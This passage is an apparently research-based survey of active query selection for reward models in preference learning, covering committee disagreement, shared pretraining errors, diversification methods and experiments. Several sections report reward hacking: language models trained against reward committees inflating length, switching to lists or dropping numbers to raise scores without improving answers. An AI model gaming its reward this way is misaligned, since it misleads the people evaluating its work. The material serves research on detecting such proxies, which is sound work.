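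A prediction of 0.5 would also fit annotators who each answer at random, and the two situations should be handled differently. The learner can tell them apart only if it records which annotator gave each answer. An annotator with a firm rule will favour the same feature on all of ten conflicting pairs, whereas one who answers at random will do so only 0.2% of the time.

Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model differences between annotators. Each annotator gets a reliability β, and the probability that they prefer A becomes

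1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

An annotator with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a large β nearly always picks the response with the higher reward. The learner can then choose the annotator as well as the query.

The most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. An annotator's reliability, β, changes the factor p(1 − p) in the information formula from D-optimal design to β²p(1 − p). If two responses are about equally good, an annotator with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. But if their rewards differ by 3, the annotator with β = 1 provides 4.6 times as much, because the more reliable annotator's answer is almost certain in advance and so provides little information about the size of the difference. Greater reliability always helps when the goal is to determine which of two opposite reward hypotheses is true.

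The best pair to label therefore depends on who labels it, and vice versa. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses pairs and annotators together by D-optimal design. Unlike most earlier methods, it lets each annotator's reliability vary by subject, so one person can be a good judge of code and a poor judge of medical advice. The combined method produced better reward estimates than choosing at random or selecting only the pairs or only the annotators.

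All these methods assume that annotators share one reward and differ only in how closely they follow it. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators may also differ in values, in which case someone has to decide whose preferences the reward model should represent. It could represent the average preferences, those of a particular group or those of each person separately.

Choosing which annotators to ask can entrench a proxy if the learner treats a difference in values as a difference in reliability. Suppose two annotators reward length, a third rewards correctness, and the learner fits one shared reward to their answers on pairs where the shorter response is the correct one. Length fits best, so the third annotator, who keeps choosing the shorter response, gets a negative β (estimated reliability). A learner that prefers annotators with a high β will then stop asking the only one who rewards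 correctness.

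## What happens when every committee member relies on the same proxy?

Even when all the annotators reward correctness, a learner can miss this if every member of its committee rewards length. For example, four such members might differ only in how much weight they give to length. On a conflicting pair, where A is correct and B is far longer, they might give A probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.15 of being preferred. The information gain is 0.010 bits, compared with 0.531 bits for the earlier committee, in which two members rewarded correctness. On a close pair, where both responses are correct and A is a few words longer, the four might predict 0.5, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.7. The information gain is then 0.019 bits, so the learner selects that pair first. A label on the conflicting pair would probably contradict all four members, but the learner is unlikely to request it.

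Keeping a whole distribution over a model's weights doesn't solve the problem. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that Bayesian logistic regression, which keeps such a distribution, can still be confidently wrong where correlated inputs leave gaps in the training data.

Enlarging the committee helps only if training sometimes produces a member that rewards correctness. If one training run in a hundred does, a committee of five has a 5% chance of containing such a member, and a committee of 100, the size Google DeepMind has used, has a 63% chance. But one such member among 100 adds little disagreement. If that member gives the correct response 0.9 and the other 99 give it 0.1, the variance is 0.006, about the same as for the close pair.

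### What disagreement leaves out

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors a committee's disagreement can reveal. In the simplest case, each member's score for a response is the response's true quality, plus an error c that all J members share, plus an error u that is that member's own. If these errors are independent, then

variance of the committee's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

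expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their mean. The shared error c is missing from the second formula.

Suppose that in one committee of four, the shared error has variance 0.9 and the individual errors each have variance 0.1, and that in another committee of four these numbers are reversed. The first committee's average error has variance 0.925 and its disagreement is 0.075, while the second's values are 0.325 and 0.675. A learner that trusted disagreement would therefore consider the second committee less reliable, even though the first committee's average error has the larger variance.

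No method that uses only the members' scores can fix this. Afrin and Shihab prove it by adding an arbitrary amount to the true quality of each response and subtracting the same amount from every member's error, which leaves the scores unchanged. If all members give long answers an extra point, length may really be worth a point or they may all be making the same mistake, and the scores fit both explanations equally well. Deciding between the two requires outside evidence, such as a human label, or an additional assumption.

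The outside evidence has errors too. If a developer measures the committee's errors against a stronger judge whose ratings are noisy, the noise shifts every member's measured error by the same amount, so it looks exactly like a shared error. Two judges with independent errors would solve the problem, but such judges are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

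### How many independent opinions a committee has

If every two members' errors have correlation ρ, averaging n members reduces the error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. This effective size never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones and 100 members are worth 1.98.

Panels of language models acting as judges are also equivalent to only a few independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across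 families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Committee members all learn from the same set of preference labels, which these judges did not, so a committee's errors could well be more correlated.

An average correlation can also hide shared errors on the pairs where the proxy and the intended reward conflict. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which derives the same ceiling on effective size, separately analyses judges that fail together on one vulnerable subgroup. Conflicting pairs can be such a subgroup. Suppose each member errs independently on 10% of ordinary pairs, and all of them err on the 5% of pairs where length and correctness conflict. Their errors have an overall correlation of only 0.31, which suggests an effective size of up to three. But on the conflicting pairs, the whole committee provides no more information than a single member.

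### Members that share a pretrained model

Pretraining on large amounts of text is a likely source of shared error in language models. Developers usually start every committee member from the same pretrained model because fine-tuning it takes far fewer labels than training a new network. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether such a committee could choose useful queries. They knew of no earlier work that fine-tuned language models on actively selected human feedback.

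Gleave and Irving used a model with 417 million parameters and 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each committee member started as a copy of the pretrained model with a new, randomly initialised final layer, and training then adjusted the whole network. To make the members differ, each ignored a random half of the labels and counted the rest twice. For each query, the learner drew 16 pairs at random and chose the one that its acquisition rule ranked highest, until it had 4,096 labels. They compared random choice with uncertainty sampling, with the variance of the members' predictions, and with Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and follows that member's highest predicted reward. They repeated each test with five random seeds.

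None of the rules significantly outperformed random choice. The same was true with 1,024 labels, and when the researchers tested the reward models on summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained committees on labels drawn from those probabilities, which let them measure exactly how wrong each prediction was and how much of the uncertainty was label noise. The rank correlation between the committee's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so variance explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The committees' average predictions were well calibrated, meaning responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. But calibration depends on total uncertainty, and the committees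 were poor at separating lack of knowledge from label noise.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They wrote that staying close to the pretrained model saves labels but removes the diversity that makes disagreement informative. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead, or using thousands of members, since the correlation was still rising at 42 members.

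The experiment's result has other possible explanations, some of which the researchers raised. It came from a single task, where random choice may already be hard to beat. There was also little room for improvement, because a model of this size agreed with only 61.8% of test labels even after training on the full dataset. Choosing from only 16 candidates probably wasn't the obstacle. If 5% of pairs conflict, 16 random pairs include at least one conflicting pair 56% of the time, so a perfect selector could still have asked about conflicts eleven times as often as random choice. But the study measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons, which would barely rise if a learner gave up a proxy, because the learner would improve only on the rare pairs where the proxy fails.

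### Reward hacks that every member accepts

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, directly tested the suspicion about pretraining. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task. They repeated this at three model sizes, up to 3 billion parameters.

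The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their scores diverged when one of them selected the best of several responses. Models with the same pretraining as the selecting model overrated the selected responses, while models with different pretraining scored them much lower. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Larger models showed the same gap.

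Separate pretraining also made the committees more useful as a reward. On Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models, responses picked by the average score of five separately pretrained members beat the original model's responses 90% of the time, according to an even larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for five members that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model.

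But some errors survived. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against the separately pretrained committees and looked for *reward hacks*, changes that raise the score without making the response better:

- Answers from a chatbot turned into lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred them or not, but the share rose to roughly 50% during training.
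- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the committee greatly exaggerated this preference.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped their numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong.

The committee members agreed that these changes were improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this happened because all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, although committees tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses. The study didn't use the committees to choose queries. If it had, committees whose members were pretrained differently would probably have flagged more pairs, but their members might still have agreed on a pair that compared a list with a better plain answer,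 leaving it unflagged.

Later work suggests that reward models can get shared values, as well as shared mistakes, from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences between the values favoured by reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of open language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. If every committee member were built on the same family, they would all inherit that family's leanings.

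Mixing evaluators from different families doesn't always prevent reward hacking either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average rating of four evaluators from different families. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first and then fell, while the average rating kept climbing. This doesn't prove that all four evaluators shared the error, because an average can rise when only some of them are wrong.

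*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if committee members are independent products of the same training procedure, their average approaches the procedure's average reward as the committee grows. A language model trained on the committee likewise approaches the one that this average reward would produce. The remaining gap shrinks as 1/√n for n members. If the procedure favours length, a larger committee therefore favours length more reliably.

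A shared error can have a large effect on the language model. In one analysis, ideal training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/λ), up to a common factor, where r is the response's reward and λ is the penalty for departing from the original model. If every committee member overrates long wrong answers by one point, the error multiplies the odds of such an answer against a correctly scored one by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 148 at λ = 0.2.

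### Training the members to disagree

Random seeds produce diversity only by accident. *Diversify and Disambiguate* makes it part of the training objective. The method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which acts as a committee member. It needs labelled data that the proxy and the intended feature explain equally well, and unlabelled data on which they differ. Training minimises

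Σ fit(i) + λ₁ Σ MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σ reg(i),

where the first and last sums run over heads and the middle sum runs over pairs of heads. The term fit(i) is the ordinary loss of head i on the labelled data. MI(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, or how much one prediction reveals about the other. The term reg(i) stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled example the same answer.

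Suppose length and correctness favour different answers in half of the unlabelled pairs. Two heads that both reward length always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If one rewards length and the other rewards correctness, they agree on half the pairs, and one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. Their mutual information is then 0, the lowest possible value. A head that always disagrees with the length head would also have 1 bit of mutual information with it, because its predictions can be worked out from the length head's. The loss therefore discourages heads from always disagreeing as well as from always agreeing.

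After training, the learner ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads' predictions differ and asks a person to label the top few. It keeps the head that gets the most of them right. The learner uses these labels only to choose among trained heads, so very few can be enough.

DivDis was trained on images of birds in which bird type and background matched in every labelled example but not in every unlabelled one. With two heads and 16 labels, it reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Using labels to choose between those two networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to recognise the birds. DivDis with 4 labels also did better than two methods that trained on 128.

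Labels in these tests were reliable, and less accurate annotators would need to provide more of them. If two heads conflict on every queried pair and annotators are right 80% of the time, one label picks the right head 80% of the time and a majority vote of five labels picks it 94% of the time. At the lawyers' accuracy of 66.9%, a majority vote of 15 labels picks it 91% of the time. Fifteen labels is still a small number for a preference dataset, but they can identify the right head only if one of the heads rewards correctness.

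### When trained disagreement fails

DivDis may not find a head that uses the intended feature if that feature is hard to learn. In one test, each image combined four small pictures, any of which could explain the labels. With four heads, the best head for handwritten digits reached 99.4% accuracy, but the best head for photographs of objects reached only 53.4%. For the photographs, guessing gives 50% and training on the right feature gives 68.7%. Correctness is more like the photographs, since checking an answer is much harder than counting its words.

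The unlabelled data matter just as much. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that rewards members for contradicting each other on unlabelled data. In both theory and experiments, DivDis worked best when the proxy and the true feature conflicted on half the unlabelled examples, and D-BAT worked best when they conflicted on all of them. At other rates of conflict, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Both methods dropped to chance as the conflicts disappeared.

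This is a problem for preference data, where conflicting pairs may be rare. If length and correctness conflict on 5% of the unlabelled pairs, a length head and a correctness head have a mutual information of 0.71 bits. The loss then penalises the two heads that the learner needs, and changing one head's predictions on many other pairs can lower it further, even if the only effect is to make the heads disagree more. A developer could gather unlabelled responses from more varied sources, or construct conflicting pairs, but would first need some idea of which proxies to look for.

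Benoit and colleagues also found that the network's architecture and pretraining affect which features the members find. Accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points when they used the second-best combination instead of the best. They could choose unlabelled data on which one architecture learned the true feature and another did no better than guessing. Using more than two members brought no meaningful improvement in their experiments, but in the four-picture test, four heads found more of the features than two did. Extra heads may therefore help when there are several proxies to separate, but they don't make up for unsuitable unlabelled data or a network that can't learn the feature.

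Letting the heads share less of the network may help. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of reward-model committees in which members with their own low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights inside the network) resisted reward hacking better than members that were only separate linear heads.

### Diversity in reward models

Recent reward model ensembles often use diversity for a different purpose, to represent differences between people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward models so that, for every pair of responses, the share of models that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 30% of annotators prefer the shorter of two answers, about 30% of the models should score it higher.

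A committee can miss a proxy when all its members rely on it. If all annotators prefer the correct answer, and the correct answer is also the longer one in every labelled pair, models that all reward length will match the annotators perfectly. Conversely, if a pair splits the annotators 70 to 30, the members will disagree about it however many labels the learner collects. An acquisition rule that treated this disagreement as a lack of data would keep selecting the pair, even though the annotators really do differ in opinion.

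*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) keeps a trained network fixed and builds many reward heads on top of it. The heads follow the main directions in which chosen and rejected responses differ inside the network, and a developer can reweight them to suit new preferences. This can separate a proxy from the intended feature if the two sometimes conflict in the data. If correctness and length vary equally and have a correlation of 0.95, one direction is correctness plus length, with 97.5% of the variation, and the other is correctness minus length, with 2.5%. A head for the second direction would help the learner distinguish correctness from length, but such a small direction would be easy to overlook among the thousands in a real network. If the correlation were 1, there would be no variation in the second direction to find.

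### Evidence from outside the committee

A learner can also use the source of each pair. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues group the pool by source, such as the hospital that supplied a medical image, and average the model's uncertainty over each group. Their learner takes most or all of its queries from the most uncertain groups. In preference data, a source could be a subject area or the model that wrote the responses.

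The researchers tested this on coloured digits, where 90% of the pool had one relation between colour and label and 10% had the reverse. One of four sources held the exceptions, but the learner had no information about which one. The best version of the method needed 106 labels to reach 70% accuracy on the worst group. Drawing equally from every source took 360 labels, uncertainty sampling on individual images took 736, and random choice never reached 70%. The advantage shrank when the researchers mixed the two kinds of image within sources.

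The score has two weaknesses for exposing a proxy. It averages the members' individual entropies, which information gain subtracts as label noise, so a source full of near-ties would also rank highly. It also works only if the model has learned something about the intended feature. If a reward model gives correctness and length one point each, the two cancel on a pair where they conflict. The prediction is then 0.5, compared with 0.88 on a pair where they agree, so a source with many conflicts gets a higher score. If the model gives length two points and correctness none, it is equally confident about both pairs, and the conflicts don't raise the source's score.

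Random queries are the simplest remedy for sampling bias, and they could work well with a committee like Gleave and Irving's because each member ignores a random half of the labels. If a random query selects a conflicting pair, there is a 94% chance that some of five members will train on the answer and others will not, which could be enough for them to start disagreeing about similar pairs.

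## Have selected queries separated intended features from proxies in experiments?

An experiment can show whether selected queries separate intended features from proxies only if the researchers know what the proxy is and measure how much the model relies on it. Gleave and Irving's test on summaries measured only ordinary accuracy. *Diversify and Disambiguate* measured reliance on a known proxy, but it trained the model's heads to disagree, which ordinary query selection does not do. Few studies of ordinary query selection meet both conditions.

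### Accurate rewards, wrong behaviour

Ordinary accuracy can be high even when a learned reward is badly wrong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robots. A program with access to the true reward labelled 52,326 comparisons per task. The reward models' inputs included the features that the true reward depends on, along with distractors such as joint angles. The researchers then trained each robot on its learned reward and counted how often it succeeded.

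| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the good behaviour, so the fault was in the reward, not the robot's training. The reaching arm folded up and spun because fast rotation correlated slightly with high reward in the training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Its reward model had learned to minimise the signed rather than the absolute distance to the mouth. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where both distances give the same ranking of behaviours.

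Removing the distractors greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose proxy was a misuse of a relevant feature. Increasing the number of labeled comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the reaching arm's success rate only from 4% to 10%, but raised the feeding robot's from 6% to 60%.

Noisy labels made the learned rewards worse, and test accuracy again did little to reveal the problem. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect answer, and two of them produced test accuracy at least as high as perfect answers did, but far worse behaviour. In one test, a simulated person who answered by the Bradley-Terry formula mislabelled under 3% of the pairs, and adding more such labels seemed to do harm.

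They also tried collecting new labels during training. After each round, they took 10 trajectories from the newly trained robot and labelled every pair that included at least one new trajectory. They then updated the reward model and the robot. After 50 repetitions, the reward was still wrong. They labelled all the new pairs instead of choosing some by disagreement, so the experiment didn't test selection. It does suggest that labels on the behaviour a wrong reward produces may not be enough to correct that reward.

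### Birds on the wrong background

The clearest success for selection comes from Tamkin and colleagues' task of classifying bird photographs, which gave the fivefold saving mentioned earlier. The learner was a single network, not a committee, and was first fine-tuned on labels for 40 randomly chosen images. It then repeatedly requested labels for the five images where it gave its top class the lowest probability, and retrained, until it had 320 more labels. With two classes, this rule ranks images exactly as uncertainty sampling by entropy does.

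They ran similar tests on three other datasets. The last column gives the factor by which selection reduced the number of labels needed to match the final accuracy of random labelling.

| Dataset | What differs between training and testing | Accuracy gain (points) | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background matches the bird in 95% of training images, 50% of test images | 11 | 5 times |
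| Treeperson | Buildings accompany people, and trees their absence, in 90% of training images, 50% of test images | 2 | 1.6 times |
| iWildCam | New camera locations and a different mix of species | 9 | 1.8 times |
| Amazon reviews | New reviewers | 1 | 1.3 times |

Only Waterbirds and Treeperson have a known proxy. On both, the learner was much more likely than random selection to choose images in which the proxy and the intended feature conflict, although it had no information about which feature was the proxy. On Waterbirds, accuracy on these conflicting images rose by 25 points. The benefit was much smaller on Treeperson, which uses unedited photographs.

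A further test supports the idea that the conflicts caused the gain. Tamkin and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50% to 95% of the training images. Both the advantage of selection and the oversampling of mismatched images grew with the match rate, as the 1/p ceiling predicts.

Without pretraining, selection brought no gain on Waterbirds. The network oversampled images with water backgrounds regardless of the bird, so the proxy was guiding its queries. There is less evidence on how pretraining helps. A linear classifier using the pretrained network's internal features identified the combination of bird and background 40% of the time, compared with 31% using an untrained network's features and 25% by guessing.

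Even with pretrained models, selection did no better than random choice, or did worse, on images of tumour tissue and on satellite photographs, perhaps because these images differ so much from the ones used in pretraining. The same problem might arise when a reward model scores answers in a specialised field.

Uncertainty sampling had favourable conditions in these tests. A network that gives weight to both bird and background gets conflicting cues from a mismatched image, so its prediction moves towards 0.5 and uncertainty sampling selects the image. The labels were also fairly reliable, which Tamkin and colleagues list as a requirement. With human preferences, uncertainty sampling would also use labels on near-ties.

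### Gridworlds with a glass of water

Chen and colleagues ran the closest test of preference query selection. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six tasks in which an agent moves around a small grid. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Agents in the recorded runs usually stop at the goal, so the water is usually still when they succeed. If a reward model learns to reward still water, a new agent trained on it will learn to stop anywhere.

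The other three tasks use position or colour as the proxy, which holds in 90% of training environments. For example, the key that the agent must fetch is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in the test.

The researchers compared random pairs with three kinds of selection: information gain, volume removal and their own method, IMPEC, which ranks runs in a chain. IMPEC works as follows:

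1. It trains a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a Gaussian distribution over its weights, on randomly chosen labelled pairs. Ten sets of weights drawn from this distribution serve as the committee.
2. For each unranked run, it estimates how much information the run's place in the chain would give about the weights, and picks the run with the highest estimate.
3. It asks a person to compare that run with members of the chain, starting near the place the network predicts, until it finds where the run belongs. Equally good runs share a place.
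4. It adds a comparison between the new run and every other run in the chain to the training data.

In the last step, the learner can add "A beats C" without asking once answers show that A beats B and B beats C. Ranking 30 runs by binary search takes at most 119 answers, and the resulting order covers all 435 pairs. IMPEC gained less than this in practice because it used at least half of its queries on random pairs. On one task, 600 answers gave IMPEC 791 distinct comparisons, compared with 594 when all pairs were chosen at random.

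The derived comparisons add no information about what the person wants. A reward model that scores A above B and B above C already scores A above C, so the extra comparisons mainly give the ranked runs more weight in training.

A chain can also turn one wrong answer into several wrong comparisons. Suppose the learner is adding a run to a chain of 15, and the new run is better than all of them. If the person wrongly says it is worse than the eighth, binary search will place it just below the eighth even if every later answer is right, making eight comparisons wrong. At the 66.9% accuracy of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, all four answers needed to place the run would be right only 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low and acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to it.

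Every method was limited to 300 answers, or 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door. The table gives the true return of agents trained on the learned rewards, averaged over five runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Random pairs | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 7.33 | 14.66 | 18.13 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 11.78 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 9.75 | 17.65 |
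| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 |

Plain information gain had a lower average than random choice on four of the six tasks, and neither it nor volume removal was significantly better than random choice on any task. IMPEC had the highest average on every task except Go to Door, where all the methods did badly. But only its result on Lava-Position was significant at the usual level (p = 0.01), and correcting for six tests would raise that p-value to about 0.06. On Empty, Dynamic Obstacles and Lava, its p-values were between 0.08 and 0.10.

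The averages are uncertain because a run tends to learn either the goal or the proxy. With random pairs on Lava, the standard deviation was 12.83 around an average of 8.70. A count of failures is therefore more informative. Chen and colleagues counted failures, defined as a return of 10 or less, in 25 runs of each version of the method.

| Version | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 6 |
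| Information gain without a chain | 6 |
| IMPEC without active selection | 4 |
| IMPEC without derived comparisons | 3 |
| Full IMPEC | 2 |

Selecting pairs by information gain alone prevented no failures. Adding selection to the chain reduced failures from four to two, but if selection had no effect, a reduction at least that large would occur about a third of the time. The chain may have helped more than selection did, although even the difference between full IMPEC and random pairs could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

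The committee may be one reason for the weak result. Its ten members all come from a single Gaussian distribution over the weights, so they may not include both a reward for the goal and a reward for still water. The study didn't measure how often each method selected conflicting pairs, so it can't confirm this explanation.

Adding more random labels eventually made the results as consistent as IMPEC's, but it took 1,500 labels, and some runs still failed with 900. Chen and colleagues describe the 1,500 labels as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only the 150 random pairs IMPEC started with. IMPEC also used 150 answers to build the chain, so it needed about a fifth as many human labels.

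### Planted proxies in language models

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that planted a known proxy in the training data of a language reward model and then chose queries by committee disagreement. Researchers have measured known proxies in language models and reduced their influence in other ways.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to increase one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the majority of human annotators on 39.4% of the resulting pairs. The language-model judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Training the reward models further on pairs that labeled the exaggerated version as worse reduced their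 disagreement with people, but only to 32.5%.

A method can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on short and long versions of mathematics answers, with correctness held fixed, and found that some state-of-the-art models penalise length. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favour the longer answer. A test that includes only short correct answers and long wrong ones would miss a bias against length, because a reward that simply favoured shorter answers would get a perfect score.

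Labels that a developer already has may be enough to weaken a proxy. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's errors on a benchmark, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. On benchmark pairs where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Where the right answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and where the styles matched, it barely changed. The model therefore relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers. The method required a benchmark that separates style from correctness, but no new preference labels.

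### Ties instead of conflicts

The experiments closest to the missing direct test use pairs of equally good options. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recommend hotels. The right choice depended on price, distance and rating, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and the building's age were usually correlated with the better hotel in training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when the irrelevant details followed the training pattern, but only 64% when the pattern was reversed.

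Their theory explains why more labels of the same kind may not help. In a simplified linear model, the proxy typically keeps some weight even with unlimited data from the same distribution. Enough varied data does remove that weight if the model's inputs include every feature that drives the labels and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A reward model that measures correctness imperfectly doesn't meet these conditions, because length gives it further evidence about which response is better. Selecting queries could still help such a model, because it changes the mix of pairs.

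To fix this, the researchers added *ties*, pairs of equally good responses that differ in the proxy, and chose the winners at random. Accuracy under the reversed pattern rose from 64% to 87%. Ties can separate the hypotheses even though they aren't conflicting pairs. Under a reward for correctness, either response is equally likely to win, while under a reward for length, the longer one might win with probability 0.8. If the true reward is for correctness, a label on such a tie carries about a quarter as much evidence as a label on a conflicting pair. But labeling the tie takes no human time, as long as the two responses really are equally good.

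Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, then asked which ties to add. Their simplest rule trains a model on the ordinary comparisons and picks the ties where it most strongly favours one response. Since the responses are equally good, a strong preference must come from the proxy. They tested the rule on the hotel task and on a task where the model had to prefer safe responses, which usually contained more of a particular emoji. Each task had a pool of 2,000 ties. With 500 ties, accuracy under the reversed pattern was:

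| Task | Random ties | Selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, but on emojis it took 500 selected ties. Moya and colleagues also checked for overcorrection by testing with the proxy unrelated to quality. Selected ties still did better than random ones, scoring 92.9% against 85.7% on hotels and 81.3% against 77.5% on emojis. These are averages over only three runs, but selected ties also did better on both tasks in a single run with a larger model from another family.

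This rule does almost the opposite of uncertainty sampling, since it selects the pairs on which the model is most confident. Because it doesn't depend on disagreement, it can expose a proxy that every member of a committee shares. This works only because the developer already knows that the two responses in each pair are equally good. The developer also has to know the proxy to build these ties, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to build them when the proxy is unknown.

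The emoji data would suit a test of committee disagreement. The unsafe response has more emojis in only 2.5% of the training comparisons, or about 125 of the 5,000. Perfect selection could find these comparisons with as little as 1/40 of the labels that random choice would need. The dataset already records which response is safe, so the experiment would need no new human labels.

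## Does selection save labels when reward models learn from a fixed pool of comparisons?

Most tests of query selection on reward models involve no known proxy. Researchers count the labels a reward model needs to reach a given accuracy, or measure how well an agent trained with that model performs, and compare the result with random selection. These tests show whether selection saves labels, but not whether it exposes proxies.

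### Mixed results in control tasks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players on human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They used a committee of three reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the labels. The learner drew ten times as many random pairs as it needed and sent people the pairs on which the committee's predictions varied most. The agent kept adding new behaviour to the pool, so the pool was not strictly fixed.

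They tested selection by replacing it with random queries, using 700 simulated labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. Selection helped on some tasks, made no clear difference on others and hurt performance on a few. They described the variance score as "a crude approximation". Using fewer labels would also have saved little money in this setting. People answered a query in three to five seconds, so 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

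In an Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) tried to explain the mixed results. The first task was CartPole, where an agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. A program labelled the clips, and five networks formed the committee. Clarke tried four acquisition rules, including information gain, and none beat random choice. Retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch helped random and selected queries alike. Choosing one pair at a time instead of ten helped information gain, but not enough to beat random choice.

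Poor uncertainty estimates were an obvious possible explanation, so to test this Clarke filled half of the candidate set with copies of a single pair. Random choice then needed more labels, while information gain needed about as many as before, so the committee could at least detect redundant queries. A more likely explanation is that CartPole was too easy. Random choice solved it with around 30 labels, which is hardly enough to train a committee whose disagreements are informative.

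Selecting pairs by information gain did require fewer labels than random choice in a harder task, a four-by-four grid with a goal next to a cell of lava, though Clarke ran each method only three times. When the agent moved at random, about 95% of its clips earned no reward and about 1% reached the goal, so in about 90% of random pairs neither clip earned any reward. Without the lava, 17% of clips reached the goal and selection gave no benefit.

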